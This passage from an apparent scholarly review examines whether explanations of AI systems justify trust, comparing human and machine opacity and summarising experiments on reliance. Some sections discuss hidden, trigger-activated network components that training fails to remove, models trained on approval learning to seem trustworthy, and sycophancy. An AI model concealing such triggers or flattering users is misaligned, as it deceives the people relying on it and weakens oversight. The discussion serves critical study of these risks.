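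Some follow-up studies on choice blindness support this. People who had explained why they preferred a face they had not chosen tended to pick that face in a later round. In an experiment by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, people rated a political statement and then received false feedback that showed them holding the opposite view. Many didn't notice and defended that view. A week later their attitudes were still different from their original ones, especially if they had given reasons.

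People therefore tend to live up to their stated reasons, but this can make a decision-maker more predictable without making her decisions better. A doctor might send a patient home because the ward is full, but tell herself it was because he has family to look after him. If she then lives up to this reason, she may give too much weight to family when deciding about her next patient.

Peters also infers from the rarity of accusations of inconsistency that people usually keep to the reasons they give. This is weaker evidence, because few people are in a position to notice inconsistency. A patient normally hears the reason for one decision and never learns how the doctor treated anyone else. Researchers who compared many decisions by the same person found considerable inconsistency, which is why Goldberg's formulas could outperform the psychologists whose judgments they were modelled on.

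A network does not have this problem with consistency, because it treats two patients with identical records identically, but the explanation may misdescribe how it reaches its decisions. An explicit-rule system avoids both problems. If a hospital publishes its points scale and follows it, the stated reason is the process that produced the decision, and the hospital follows it more reliably than any doctor follows the reasons she gives. Peters is sympathetic to such readable models, and the argument concerns only black boxes with a separate program to explain them.

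Language models that write out their own reasons are an intermediate case. A reason the model gives can affect the rest of a conversation, because its later output depends on its earlier words. The next conversation starts without that reason unless someone has stored it, so a doctor who heard the reason for one patient could not count on the model to apply it to the next.

A doctor may learn a sound rule in training, practise it until she applies it without thinking, and eventually forget it. Peters thinks that her intuition, though opaque, deserves more trust than a network's correlations, because it began as deliberate reasoning that other doctors had checked. Peters admits, however, that experts absorb prejudices in the same way. Good teaching is a reason to expect good intuitions, but a hospital would still want to see how often they had been right.

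### Institutions that check people

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure objected in 2021 that comparing one brain with one network leaves out most of what makes human decisions trustworthy. A judge works under rules of evidence, gives reasons in public and faces appeal, and these safeguards can correct faults she can't see in herself. Maclure argues that any organisation that automates important decisions should have a legal duty to show that it can explain and justify them. In his view, this duty follows from the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that citizens are owed justifications they could accept.

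Social rules also help outsiders understand a decision. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) points out that we can often use the norms of an office to explain what an official did, even if the official can't explain it. This fits the evidence that people predict one another largely from roles and routines. Like those predictions, such explanations are less reliable when circumstances change.

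Zerilli and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They say that appeals are limited and that committees may accept bad reasons. They cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which someone asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. People agreed more often if the person added "because I have to make copies", which gives no real reason. In the full results, however, this empty reason helped when the person wanted to copy 5 pages but not when they wanted to copy 20, while a real reason helped in both cases. People seem to pay more attention to reasons when more is at stake, as is usually the case in a court or a hospital.

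A better answer is that institutions can check machines too. A hospital can audit a network's errors, let patients appeal to a doctor, and withdraw the network if it performs badly. For low-risk uses, thorough testing and a right of appeal may be enough for public accountability. In serious cases, however, whoever hears an appeal needs to know what the decision was based on, and an unfaithful explanation could mislead her as easily as it misleads the patient.

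Institutions can also punish people, but not machines. Zerilli and colleagues think this counts in the machine's favour, since people need penalties only because they have motives to behave badly. That is plausible for a program that outputs a risk score, but less so for a system that developers train to win approval or reward, which may learn to win them in ways nobody intended. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that because machines can't be held responsible, their outputs are also limited in when they can be reasons for belief. But a thermometer can't be held responsible either, and its readings are still good evidence if it has been accurate before. Responsibility matters more when we have to take someone's word for something we can't check.

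### Whether equal opacity calls for equal standards

*Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* grants that people and machines are equally opaque but denies that we should therefore treat them alike. Hill argues that human brains evolved slowly, in similar environments, and differ little from one another, while AI systems change quickly and are trained on very different data for very different purposes. We don't know how a doctor's brain works, but we have long experience of what human brains do. Hill borrows an extreme example from writers who fear that AI could destroy humanity. No person will decide to turn the universe into paper clips, but an AI system might, if its hidden workings led it to do so as a way of fulfilling its instructions.

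Hill makes a similar point about discrimination. A network trained on biased decisions may copy familiar prejudices, but it may also develop new ones that nobody thinks to look for. Zerilli and colleagues answer worries about bias by pointing out that people are biased too, but Hill thinks this answer covers only the prejudices we already know about.

Hill's argument depends on similarity to known cases, so it has the same limits as other arguments from similarity. The psychiatrists Milgram surveyed had a lifetime's experience of people and still badly mispredicted what volunteers would do, and offers in the ultimatum game varied widely between societies. But these surprises fell within a fairly narrow range. The volunteers obeyed an authority, as people had often done before, though nobody expected so many to.

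The case for a stricter standard for machines is strongest for new, powerful systems and weakest for narrow ones with a long record. A network that predicts readmissions can fail only by producing a wrong number, and a hospital can measure how often it does. A system that writes its own plans and acts on them can fail in many more ways, and people have had much less time to learn what they are. Hill accepts that the difference between people and machines might disappear if there were only one kind of opaque AI, it changed slowly, and we had watched it for a long time.

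An unexpected fault is more serious in a network that is widely copied. Suppose each of 1,000 doctors independently has a 1% chance of holding a dangerous misconception. About ten will hold it, and their colleagues may notice that their patients do worse. If 1,000 hospitals instead use the same network, and it has a 1% chance of the same fault, there is a 99% chance that no hospital is affected and a 1% chance that every hospital is. The average harm is the same, but in the bad case no hospital has better results to compare with. Zerilli and colleagues say that decisions with wide effects, such as those of supreme courts and army commanders, call for a high standard whoever makes them. On that principle, a widely copied network should meet a stricter standard than a single doctor because its decisions affect more people, not because it is a machine.

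### Reading and editing a network

Some AI researchers believe that accessible internals give machines a large advantage over people. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, calls the human brain a black box, since scanners detect only coarse traces of the activity in its 86 billion neurons. She calls neural networks "white boxes" because developers can read and change every weight. Later that year, she and Quintin Pope developed the argument in "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

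Their main example is gradient descent, the standard method of training. An algorithm calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the network's error, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. For each weight, the rule is

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

Suppose a tiny model predicts a patient's risk of readmission as w × admissions, with w = 0.05. It gives a patient with two admissions a risk of 0.10, but the patient does return, so the correct answer was 1. The squared error is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, and it changes at a rate of 2 × (0.10 − 1) × 2 = −3.6 per unit of w. With a step size of 0.01, w rises by 0.036 to 0.086, and the predicted risk rises to about 0.17. Training a large network repeats this kind of adjustment, changing billions of weights each time. Nobody can adjust a child's brain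 this way, so parents have to rely on example, reward and punishment.

Critics objected that researchers can have a model's weights without understanding them. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, agrees that researchers can read and adjust a language model in ways they can't with even a mouse's brain. But he says it might take them decades to find a satisfying explanation of why the model answered "apple" rather than "banana", whereas the designers of an aeroplane can usually explain its quirks fairly quickly. Researchers have since answered some such questions much faster, for example by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku diagnosed preeclampsia. In an earlier exchange with Belrose, Byrnes had argued that being able to adjust a thing has little to do with understanding it. Someone can change what a black box does by turning knobs on the outside, and can easily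 understand a simple thermostat that is impossible to adjust because its dial is broken.

In reply to a similar criticism, Pope said that the argument had almost nothing to do with mechanistic interpretability. He meant that an optimiser with direct access to the weights can control a system better than external rewards and punishments can, even if the person using it has no idea how the system works. Belrose, who led interpretability research at the non-profit EleutherAI, likewise thought that gradient descent was enough for adequate control and that interpretability was a bonus. Their argument therefore does not support mechanistic transparency as a ground for trust. If the argument is sound, it is a reason to trust the training process, and it applies equally to a network that nobody understands.

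Belrose says that gradient descent is almost impossible to trick, because everything the network computes enters into the calculation. But a computation influences the weight updates only if it affects the error on the training examples. In Filan's example, part of a network stays inactive until it sees the factors of RSA-2048. Slightly changing that part's weights would not change the error during training, so gradient descent would not adjust them. Many developers also shrink all the weights a little at each step, which would gradually erase the part if it did nothing during training, but perhaps not if it also did useful work.

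The training error also cannot distinguish between two methods that give the same answers on every training example. Belrose answers that gradient descent tends to favour the simplest solution that performs well, and a secret plan adds complexity without improving performance. This helps when the method we want is also the simplest. But detecting a spoon may be simpler than identifying chocolate sauce, and a network that learned to detect the spoon would still have been trained exactly as intended.

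Access to the weights has another advantage that is easier to defend. Experimenters can reset a model and repeat a test in thousands of variations, while Milgram could surprise each of his volunteers only once. Byrnes points out that this would be harder with a future system that kept learning in use, because even reading the news would make it slightly different from the system the experimenters had tested. Belrose replies that they could include such learning in the tests. They would then know how the system tends to change, but only in the circumstances they had thought to test.

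### Signs of trustworthiness

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded a non-profit that warns of the dangers of AI, draws the opposite conclusion in his 2026 post "Reasons not to trust AI". He argues that the same behaviour is weaker evidence of trustworthiness in a machine than in a person. People evolved to base trust on subtle cues that most people find hard to fake, such as nervousness when lying, and there is no reason to expect AI systems to show them. Developers also train these systems on human approval, so a system may learn to seem trustworthy whether or not it is.

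The argument about cues is doubtful as it stands. Bond and DePaulo found that people detect lies barely better than chance, so the cues can't be very informative even between human strangers. Krueger's point about training is stronger, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose 90% of honest doctors and 45% of dishonest ones would answer an awkward question frankly. If we start out thinking a doctor is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, a frank answer raises the chance that the doctor is honest from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.45), or 67%. Now suppose training leads 95% of trustworthy models and 90% of untrustworthy ones to give a frank-sounding answer. With the same starting odds, that answer raises the chance that a model is trustworthy only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51%.

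These figures are invented, but there is some evidence that training has this effect. Language models often flatter users or give the answers they want, which researchers call sycophancy. People who depend on approval, such as salesmen and politicians, learn similar habits, so we discount their friendliness. The pressure to please applies to nearly all of a language model's output.

Krueger similarly argues that someone who passes the bar exam probably has many other abilities that a lawyer needs, because these abilities tend to go together in people, but that a model can pass without having them. He adds that AI systems seem to use "alien concepts", since a change that people can't see may cause an image classifier to mislabel a picture. A reader asked whether such errors come from strange concepts or merely from a different way of processing images, which might be easier to fix. Krueger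 called this a good point and knew of no research on the question in that form.

Krueger's argument is a reason not to trust a model just because it sounds sincere or has passed an exam designed for people. It is a much weaker objection to trusting a model for its record of correct decisions on the hospital's own patients, because a model can't improve that record merely by seeming trustworthy. Krueger mentions that other writers' main reason for trusting AI systems is that people can look at their computations, even if they struggle to understand them. If a model's manner is such weak evidence, developers have more reason to examine its computations, but this doesn't show that examining them helps the doctors and patients who use the system.

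## Controlled experiments: whether seeing how a model works improves reliance on it

Researchers test whether an explanation helps a system's users by showing it to some of them but not others, then comparing how the two groups handle the same advice. They have to look at good and bad advice separately, because people who follow a system more often have not necessarily learned when to follow it.

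### Measuring appropriate reliance

Suppose the hospital's network makes 100 recommendations about sending patients home, and 80 are right. At first the doctors see only the recommendations. Then the hospital adds an explanation to each one, and the doctors' behaviour changes as follows:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (out of 80) | 64 (80%) | 72 (90%) |
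| Wrong recommendations accepted (out of 20) | 10 (50%) | 16 (80%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 30 points | 10 points |
| All recommendations accepted | 74 | 88 |

The doctors now accept more recommendations, but they have become much worse at telling right ones from wrong ones, so their trust has increased while becoming less justified.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, measure over-reliance as the share of a system's wrong answers that people accept. In the example, over-reliance rises from 50% to 80%, while under-reliance falls from 20% to 10%.

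The accuracy of the final decisions can hide this change. It is

accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b) × s

where

- q is the share of recommendations that are right;
- a is the share of right recommendations that people accept;
- b is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept;
- s is the chance that someone who rejects a wrong recommendation then finds the right answer.

When there are only two possible answers, s is 1, and the doctors' accuracy rises from 74% to 76%. They gain eight correct decisions by accepting more right advice and lose six by accepting more wrong advice. Doctors who accepted all the advice would reach 80%. But the hospital may be worse off if one kind of error is more serious than the other. If following wrong advice does twice as much harm as rejecting right advice, the total harm rises from 36 units (16 + 2 × 10) to 40 (8 + 2 × 16).

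Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that this problem affected much of the early research. In the studies they examined where explanations had apparently improved decisions, the system alone would have done better than people using it. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the system's help 75%, and the system alone 87%. When a system is that much better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will improve their results, whether or not they understand it better.

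### An apartment price model with visible workings

Most experiments on explanation give people post hoc accounts of a black-box model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues showed people how the model actually worked. They ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants in the United States and registered their hypotheses in advance.

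Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. One version of the model used two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while the other used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the formula with all its coefficients, and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and both versions predicted the same rounded price for ordinary apartments, so any difference in how people responded to those apartments had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

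In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then estimated the prices of twelve more. A comparison group worked without a model. The others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who were shown the formula for a model that used two facts about each apartment were the best at guessing its predictions, so they had evidently understood it. Yet they followed it no more closely than people followed a black-box model that used eight facts. Following it would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were.

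The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large error. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms in an invented apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom. Participants who could see the formula had the information needed to spot the mistake, but their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of participants with a black-box model. The other unusual apartment was real and had two bathrooms and one bedroom. Participants without a model estimated its price most accurately, and those who could see the formula did worse than those with a black box.

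The researchers wondered whether New York's high prices had confused people, so they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high. The results were similar. In both experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the least accurate estimates of ordinary prices. Even a model with only eight coefficients can evidently be too complicated for transparency to help.

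For the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. This allowed the researchers to calculate how far each person moved towards its advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has given the advice a weight of 0.25. The average weight was about the same for the open two-fact model and the eight-fact black box. Attributing the black box's predictions to a human expert also made no difference. This time, people with an open model were no worse than the others at correcting the model's large errors.

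Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that in the earlier experiments the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself, whereas people who had already made an estimate had noticed the odd number of bathrooms. They tested this "information overload" explanation in the fourth experiment, where half of the 800 people saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people with an open model again stayed closer to the inflated prices than people with a black box did. With the warning, people corrected the model more, and results for the open model and the black box no longer differed clearly.

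This fits overload but doesn't prove it, because a warning would help anyone who had overlooked the bathrooms, whatever the reason. Participants also received a fixed payment of between $1 and $2.50, so they had little reason to study a formula carefully. Still, these experiments are the most direct test of whether seeing a mechanism helps people rely on it, and seeing it never helped participants catch the model's errors.

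### Clinicians and biased networks

Ferrario and Loi hoped that a heat map could show a dermatologist when to overrule an image classifier. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested a very similar idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). In their study, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read cases of patients with sudden breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

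Researchers asked each clinician to diagnose two patients without help and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from an ordinary model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) describes a biased model that predicted a high chance of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of low bone density, which is common in old age but irrelevant to pneumonia.

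Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The heat maps seem to have reduced the loss by about two points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heat maps may have helped modestly, but they did not protect most clinicians from the bias.

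If we take these averages at face value, a model without heat maps does more harm than good when it is biased in more than 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%, of cases. With heat maps, the limit is 4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1), or about 33%. The averages are uncertain, so the real limits could be quite different. A hospital would still need to find out how often its model was biased, and heat maps are a poor way to do that.

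Specialists may not gain much from heat maps either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the medical research, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% of the time with a neural network's predictions. Adding heat maps raised their accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain could be due to chance.

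A heat map shows which parts of an image a network relied on, but not what it detected there. A bright patch over the lungs could mean that the network had detected pneumonia or a scanning artefact. The bone-density maps were more informative because bones were clearly irrelevant to the diagnosis. However, a clinician still had to recognise what the patch showed, realise it was irrelevant, and decide to ignore a prediction that might still have been correct.

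### Reasons for wrong answers

To test explanations more fairly than earlier studies had, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They asked 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were favourable, or to answer reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Participants earned more money for more correct answers. The model was right on 84% of the reviews, and the largest bonuses required at least 90% accuracy, so nobody could earn one just by following the model.

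Everyone who had the model's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, which was also better than the model alone. Those who also saw highlights on the words that favoured the model's answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

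On the beer reviews and law questions, people who saw reasons for the recommended answer did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, people who saw explanations did slightly better when the model was wrong. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have learned early to be careful.

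The law questions are also a small test of Muralidharan and Savulescu's proposal to have a second model argue for a black box's recommendations. No program at the time could write good explanations for these questions, so one of the researchers wrote a short argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. The proposal relies on experts to notice faulty arguments, and the participants were not such experts. They chose the wrong answer more often when they had read an argument for it.

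Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent this by presenting the case for each of the two most likely answers whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed less often with uncertain recommendations, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. In the formula above, a fall in b doesn't help much if s is low, as when someone rightly distrusts an answer to a hard question but doesn't know the right one.

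*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with explanations that people could have checked. In the experiment, 218 people rated six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. An algorithm had scored three applicants accurately and the other three 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five facts had affected each score. For one undervalued applicant, the chart showed that the final school grade had greatly lowered the score, although the CV on the same page showed an above-average grade.

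Participants noticed that something was wrong with the low scores. Their own ratings differed from those scores by about 27 points on average, compared with 15 points for the accurate ones. But people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who did not, and the charts made little difference when the scores were right. The roughly 40% of participants with recruiting experience responded the same way as the others. The charts also made people feel that they understood the system better, which may partly explain why they were less critical.

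### What the meta-analyses measure

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. This association is small, with explainability accounting for about 4% of the variation in trust.

The correlation does not show whether the trust was justified. Two-thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, which record how people feel about a system. The doctors in the opening example would probably report more trust after receiving explanations, even though they had become worse at recognising bad advice, and their answers would strengthen the correlation. Researchers could test whether the trust was justified by secretly making the system worse, as Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues propose.

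A meta-analysis of performance comes closer to measuring appropriate reliance. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with an AI system usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the system, by 0.23 of a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks and in tasks where the system was better than the people. Where the people were better than the system, the combination tended to beat both. Providing explanations of the system's output made no significant difference.

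These averages combine very different kinds of explanation, so they could hide some that work well and others that do harm. We also can't tell from them whether people did badly because they followed bad advice or rejected good advice.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people often accept wrong advice because checking it is not worth the effort. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem from scratch. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as long as answering the question.

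Experiments with 731 people and computer-generated mazes tested whether explaining an AI system's answers improves people's reliance on them. Each maze had four possible exits, and a supposed AI system picked the right one 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its choice, while others also saw a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the choice was wrong, the path went through a wall. In the first study, highlighting made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers.

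In the later studies, highlighted paths reduced over-reliance more than paths written out as "left, up, right, up", which people had to trace for themselves. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more money for right ones.

People may stop checking a system's answers when checking gains them too little. Suppose a correct answer earns them 50 cents and a careful check catches every error. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, checking adds an average of 10 cents per answer (0.2 × 50). If it is wrong only 2% of the time, checking adds one cent, and few people will bother. In a hospital, the doctor does the work of checking but the patient suffers most of the harm from an error, so the doctor may check too little even when the stakes are high.

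The maze experiments show that explanations can help, but they don't show that knowing a mechanism helps. The researchers generated the answers and the paths themselves, without using a real AI system. The paths were useful because anyone could see whether they crossed a wall. People could use them to check the answer but not the process that produced it, so the paths would have been just as useful if the answers had been chosen at random.

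Many hospital decisions depend on predictions that staff can't check in time. A nurse can check that a points scale has added up a patient's score correctly, and she may notice that someone entered the wrong age. But even if the calculation is perfectly readable, she can't check whether the patient will be back within a month, which matters most, until it is too late to change the decision.

Designers can also require checking, for example by making people wait before they see the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which measures like this reduced over-reliance. But people also rejected more good advice, and they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose a design by asking its doctors which they preferred could easily choose the wrong one.

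### Telling people where a system fails

In some recent experiments, people are told how reliable a system is in the case at hand, instead of the reasons for its answer. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 people judged from a few personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year, with advice from a model that was right 80% of the time. One group saw only the model's answers. A second group also saw its overall accuracy, a third saw its confidence in each answer, and a fourth saw its accuracy for similar people.

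| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No model | 78.0% |
| The model's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Answer and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without a model. They gained only about one or two correct answers out of 40, but both groups did slightly better than the model alone. When the model was wrong, they followed it less often if the figure they saw was low, but if the figure was high, they followed it more often than people who had seen only its answer. Information about reliability therefore helps only as far as it is accurate, and half of the model's errors in this experiment came with misleadingly high figures.

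To estimate accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict where the first would go wrong. Decision trees can be inspected, but this one had 517 nodes, and they decided not to show it to participants because it would overwhelm them. Each participant saw a single percentage from it instead, and could use that estimate without inspecting the tree.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) studied what people should learn before they use a system. They showed 418 people in Britain a network's assessments of 15 skin lesions, each with a heat map and a reliability score. Beforehand, one group learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the network's assessment. Only this kind of warning reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual assessments matched the network's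 actual performance. People did not steadily improve over the 15 cases, and the cases they saw mattered much more than what they had learned beforehand. The study measured ratings and estimates, so it doesn't show whether the warning would have led to better decisions.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more skilled participants. Twenty-three experienced quiz players competed in teams with AI agents built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much weaker than the best current models. On some questions, a team gave its own answer first. It then saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and gave a final answer.

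The teams did better with the agents than either did alone. They missed a chance to adopt a correct suggestion 3.9% of the time, and let a wrong one replace their own correct answer 1.7% of the time. But when one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate of missed chances rose to 64.5%. Confidence scores had helped in the income task, but here, when a team and an agent disagreed, the agent's confidence was barely better than chance at indicating which was right.

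Teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited particular clues in the question. This resembles the maze result, because an expert can quickly check whether an answer fits a clue. But the researchers did not assign explanations at random, so agents that cited clues may have been more convincing for other reasons. Players also tended to trust explanations that contained quotations, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was correct.

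The designs that helped gave people evidence that was likely to look different when the system was wrong, such as a path through a wall, a low confidence score or a clue that didn't fit. A heat map or a written argument can look much the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so it tends to make both kinds of answer more persuasive. Even a visible error isn't always enough, as in the hiring experiment, where people had to compare five bars with a CV to find it. The apartment warning worked better because it directed attention to the one fact that mattered.

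### Experts who understand the mechanism

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that researchers should stop trying to win users' trust with post hoc explanations and instead have qualified experts verify systems' outputs. They explicitly exempt models that people can understand without such explanations. The evidence supports such a distinction, because when a heat map fails to help a doctor, we learn little about what she could do with the real mechanism.

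None of these experiments tested people who understood both the subject and the mechanism, so they don't show how well such people would rely on a system. Participants in the apartment experiments were given a simple, accurate account of the mechanism, but they were not experts in property prices. The clinicians knew a lot about pneumonia but saw only a rough picture of what the network had done.

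The best evidence that such people could benefit comes from the researchers who ran the apartment experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues predicted from the model's coefficients that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the three-bathroom apartment to trigger that error. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. But participants who saw the same coefficients failed to notice the error.

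The researchers had plenty of time to look for a fault, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another. A doctor on a busy ward is in much the same position as the participants. Her expertise may help her interpret a coefficient, but it doesn't guarantee that she will think about it when an unusual patient arrives. But she may use the same system for years and get to know its mistakes, as the first of Ferrario and Loi's physicians did. Most of these experiments lasted less than half an hour, so they could not measure that kind of learning. The quiz players, who had longer, reduced their share of wrong answers from 28% to 18% over successive rounds.

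A hospital could therefore have different people inspect a model and use it. For example, a linear model might add one percentage point to a patient's predicted risk of readmission for every medicine they take. A pharmacist reading the formula could foresee that 20 vitamins and skin creams would raise the prediction by 20 points. She could then add a warning that appears whenever a patient has a long list of harmless products. She would need the formula to write the warning, but the doctor could follow the warning without seeing the formula.

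## Experiments and surveys on the feeling of understanding

In the hiring experiment, bar charts made people feel that they understood the algorithm better, but also brought their judgments closer to its wrong scores. A doctor might similarly feel that she understands the hospital's network better and trust it more as a result, even if she could not say how it works. Psychologists first studied this feeling with household objects and later applied the same method to judges, doctors and algorithms.

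### How asking for an explanation exposes the illusion

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the belief that we understand how things work in more detail than we do the "illusion of explanatory depth". *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a can opener and a zip. For four of these, they wrote out step by step how the item works. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

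People's ratings of their own understanding fell once they had tried to explain. The typical fall is about half a standard deviation, so about 64% of the time, someone who has not yet tried to explain a device will give a higher rating than someone who has. People were much better at judging whether they knew facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, found that children, too, overestimate their understanding of devices but not of procedures.

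One reason may be that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices. Half saw pictures of whole devices, such as a car or a stapler, and the other half saw the same devices opened up or taken apart. The first group rated their understanding at 5.37 out of 7 on average, and the second at 4.22. Seeing the parts probably reminded students how much they didn't know, since it can't have removed any knowledge.

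Seeing a mechanism can therefore make people less confident, whereas the bar charts made them more confident. This may be because a chart with five bars is easy to read and doesn't show what it leaves out, while an open car bonnet shows dozens of parts that most drivers can't name. If so, a simplified account of a network will make doctors feel better informed than a fuller one would.

Education doesn't eliminate the illusion of understanding. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists are prone to the same mistake. A radiologist might therefore overestimate her understanding of a program that reads scans because scans are her subject.

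The lower rating that people give their own understanding after trying to explain something is still only a feeling. Ethan Meyers and colleagues report in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023) that explaining how one thing works, such as a zip, also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things. The task may therefore make people more modest in general as well as showing them particular gaps. If a hospital asked its doctors to write down how the network reaches its scores before using it, the exercise would probably make them less sure of themselves, but it would not teach them how the network works.

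### Judges, recruiters and radiologists

In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) used this method to compare human and algorithmic decision-makers. They ran three experiments, each with about 400 online participants. Some participants rated their understanding of a decision-maker straight away. Others first had to explain in detail how it reached its decisions, writing "GAP" wherever they did not know something.

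| Decision-maker | Rating without explaining first | Rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge assessing the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing the same risk | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter assessing video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing the same interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist reading MRI scans | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading the same scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

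People who had not tried to explain how the decisions were made felt they understood the judge better than the algorithm, by 1.39 points. Among those who had tried, the difference was only 0.19 points. With the recruiter, a difference of 0.80 points remained even after people tried to explain. People also overrated their understanding of the algorithms, but by less than they overrated their understanding of the humans.

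Two further experiments, with 400 people each, suggest where the difference comes from. In one, the researchers told some participants that it is easy to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend and that ordinary people are good at it, and told the others that it is very difficult and that ordinary people are bad at it. Those who heard it was easy felt they better understood how they would make the judgement themselves. They also rated their understanding of how a judge would make it higher, at 4.64 compared with 3.76, though they had learned nothing about judges. Ratings of understanding for the algorithm hardly differed, at 3.96 and 3.99. After everyone had tried to explain the process, the average rating in all four groups was between 3.08 and 3.29.

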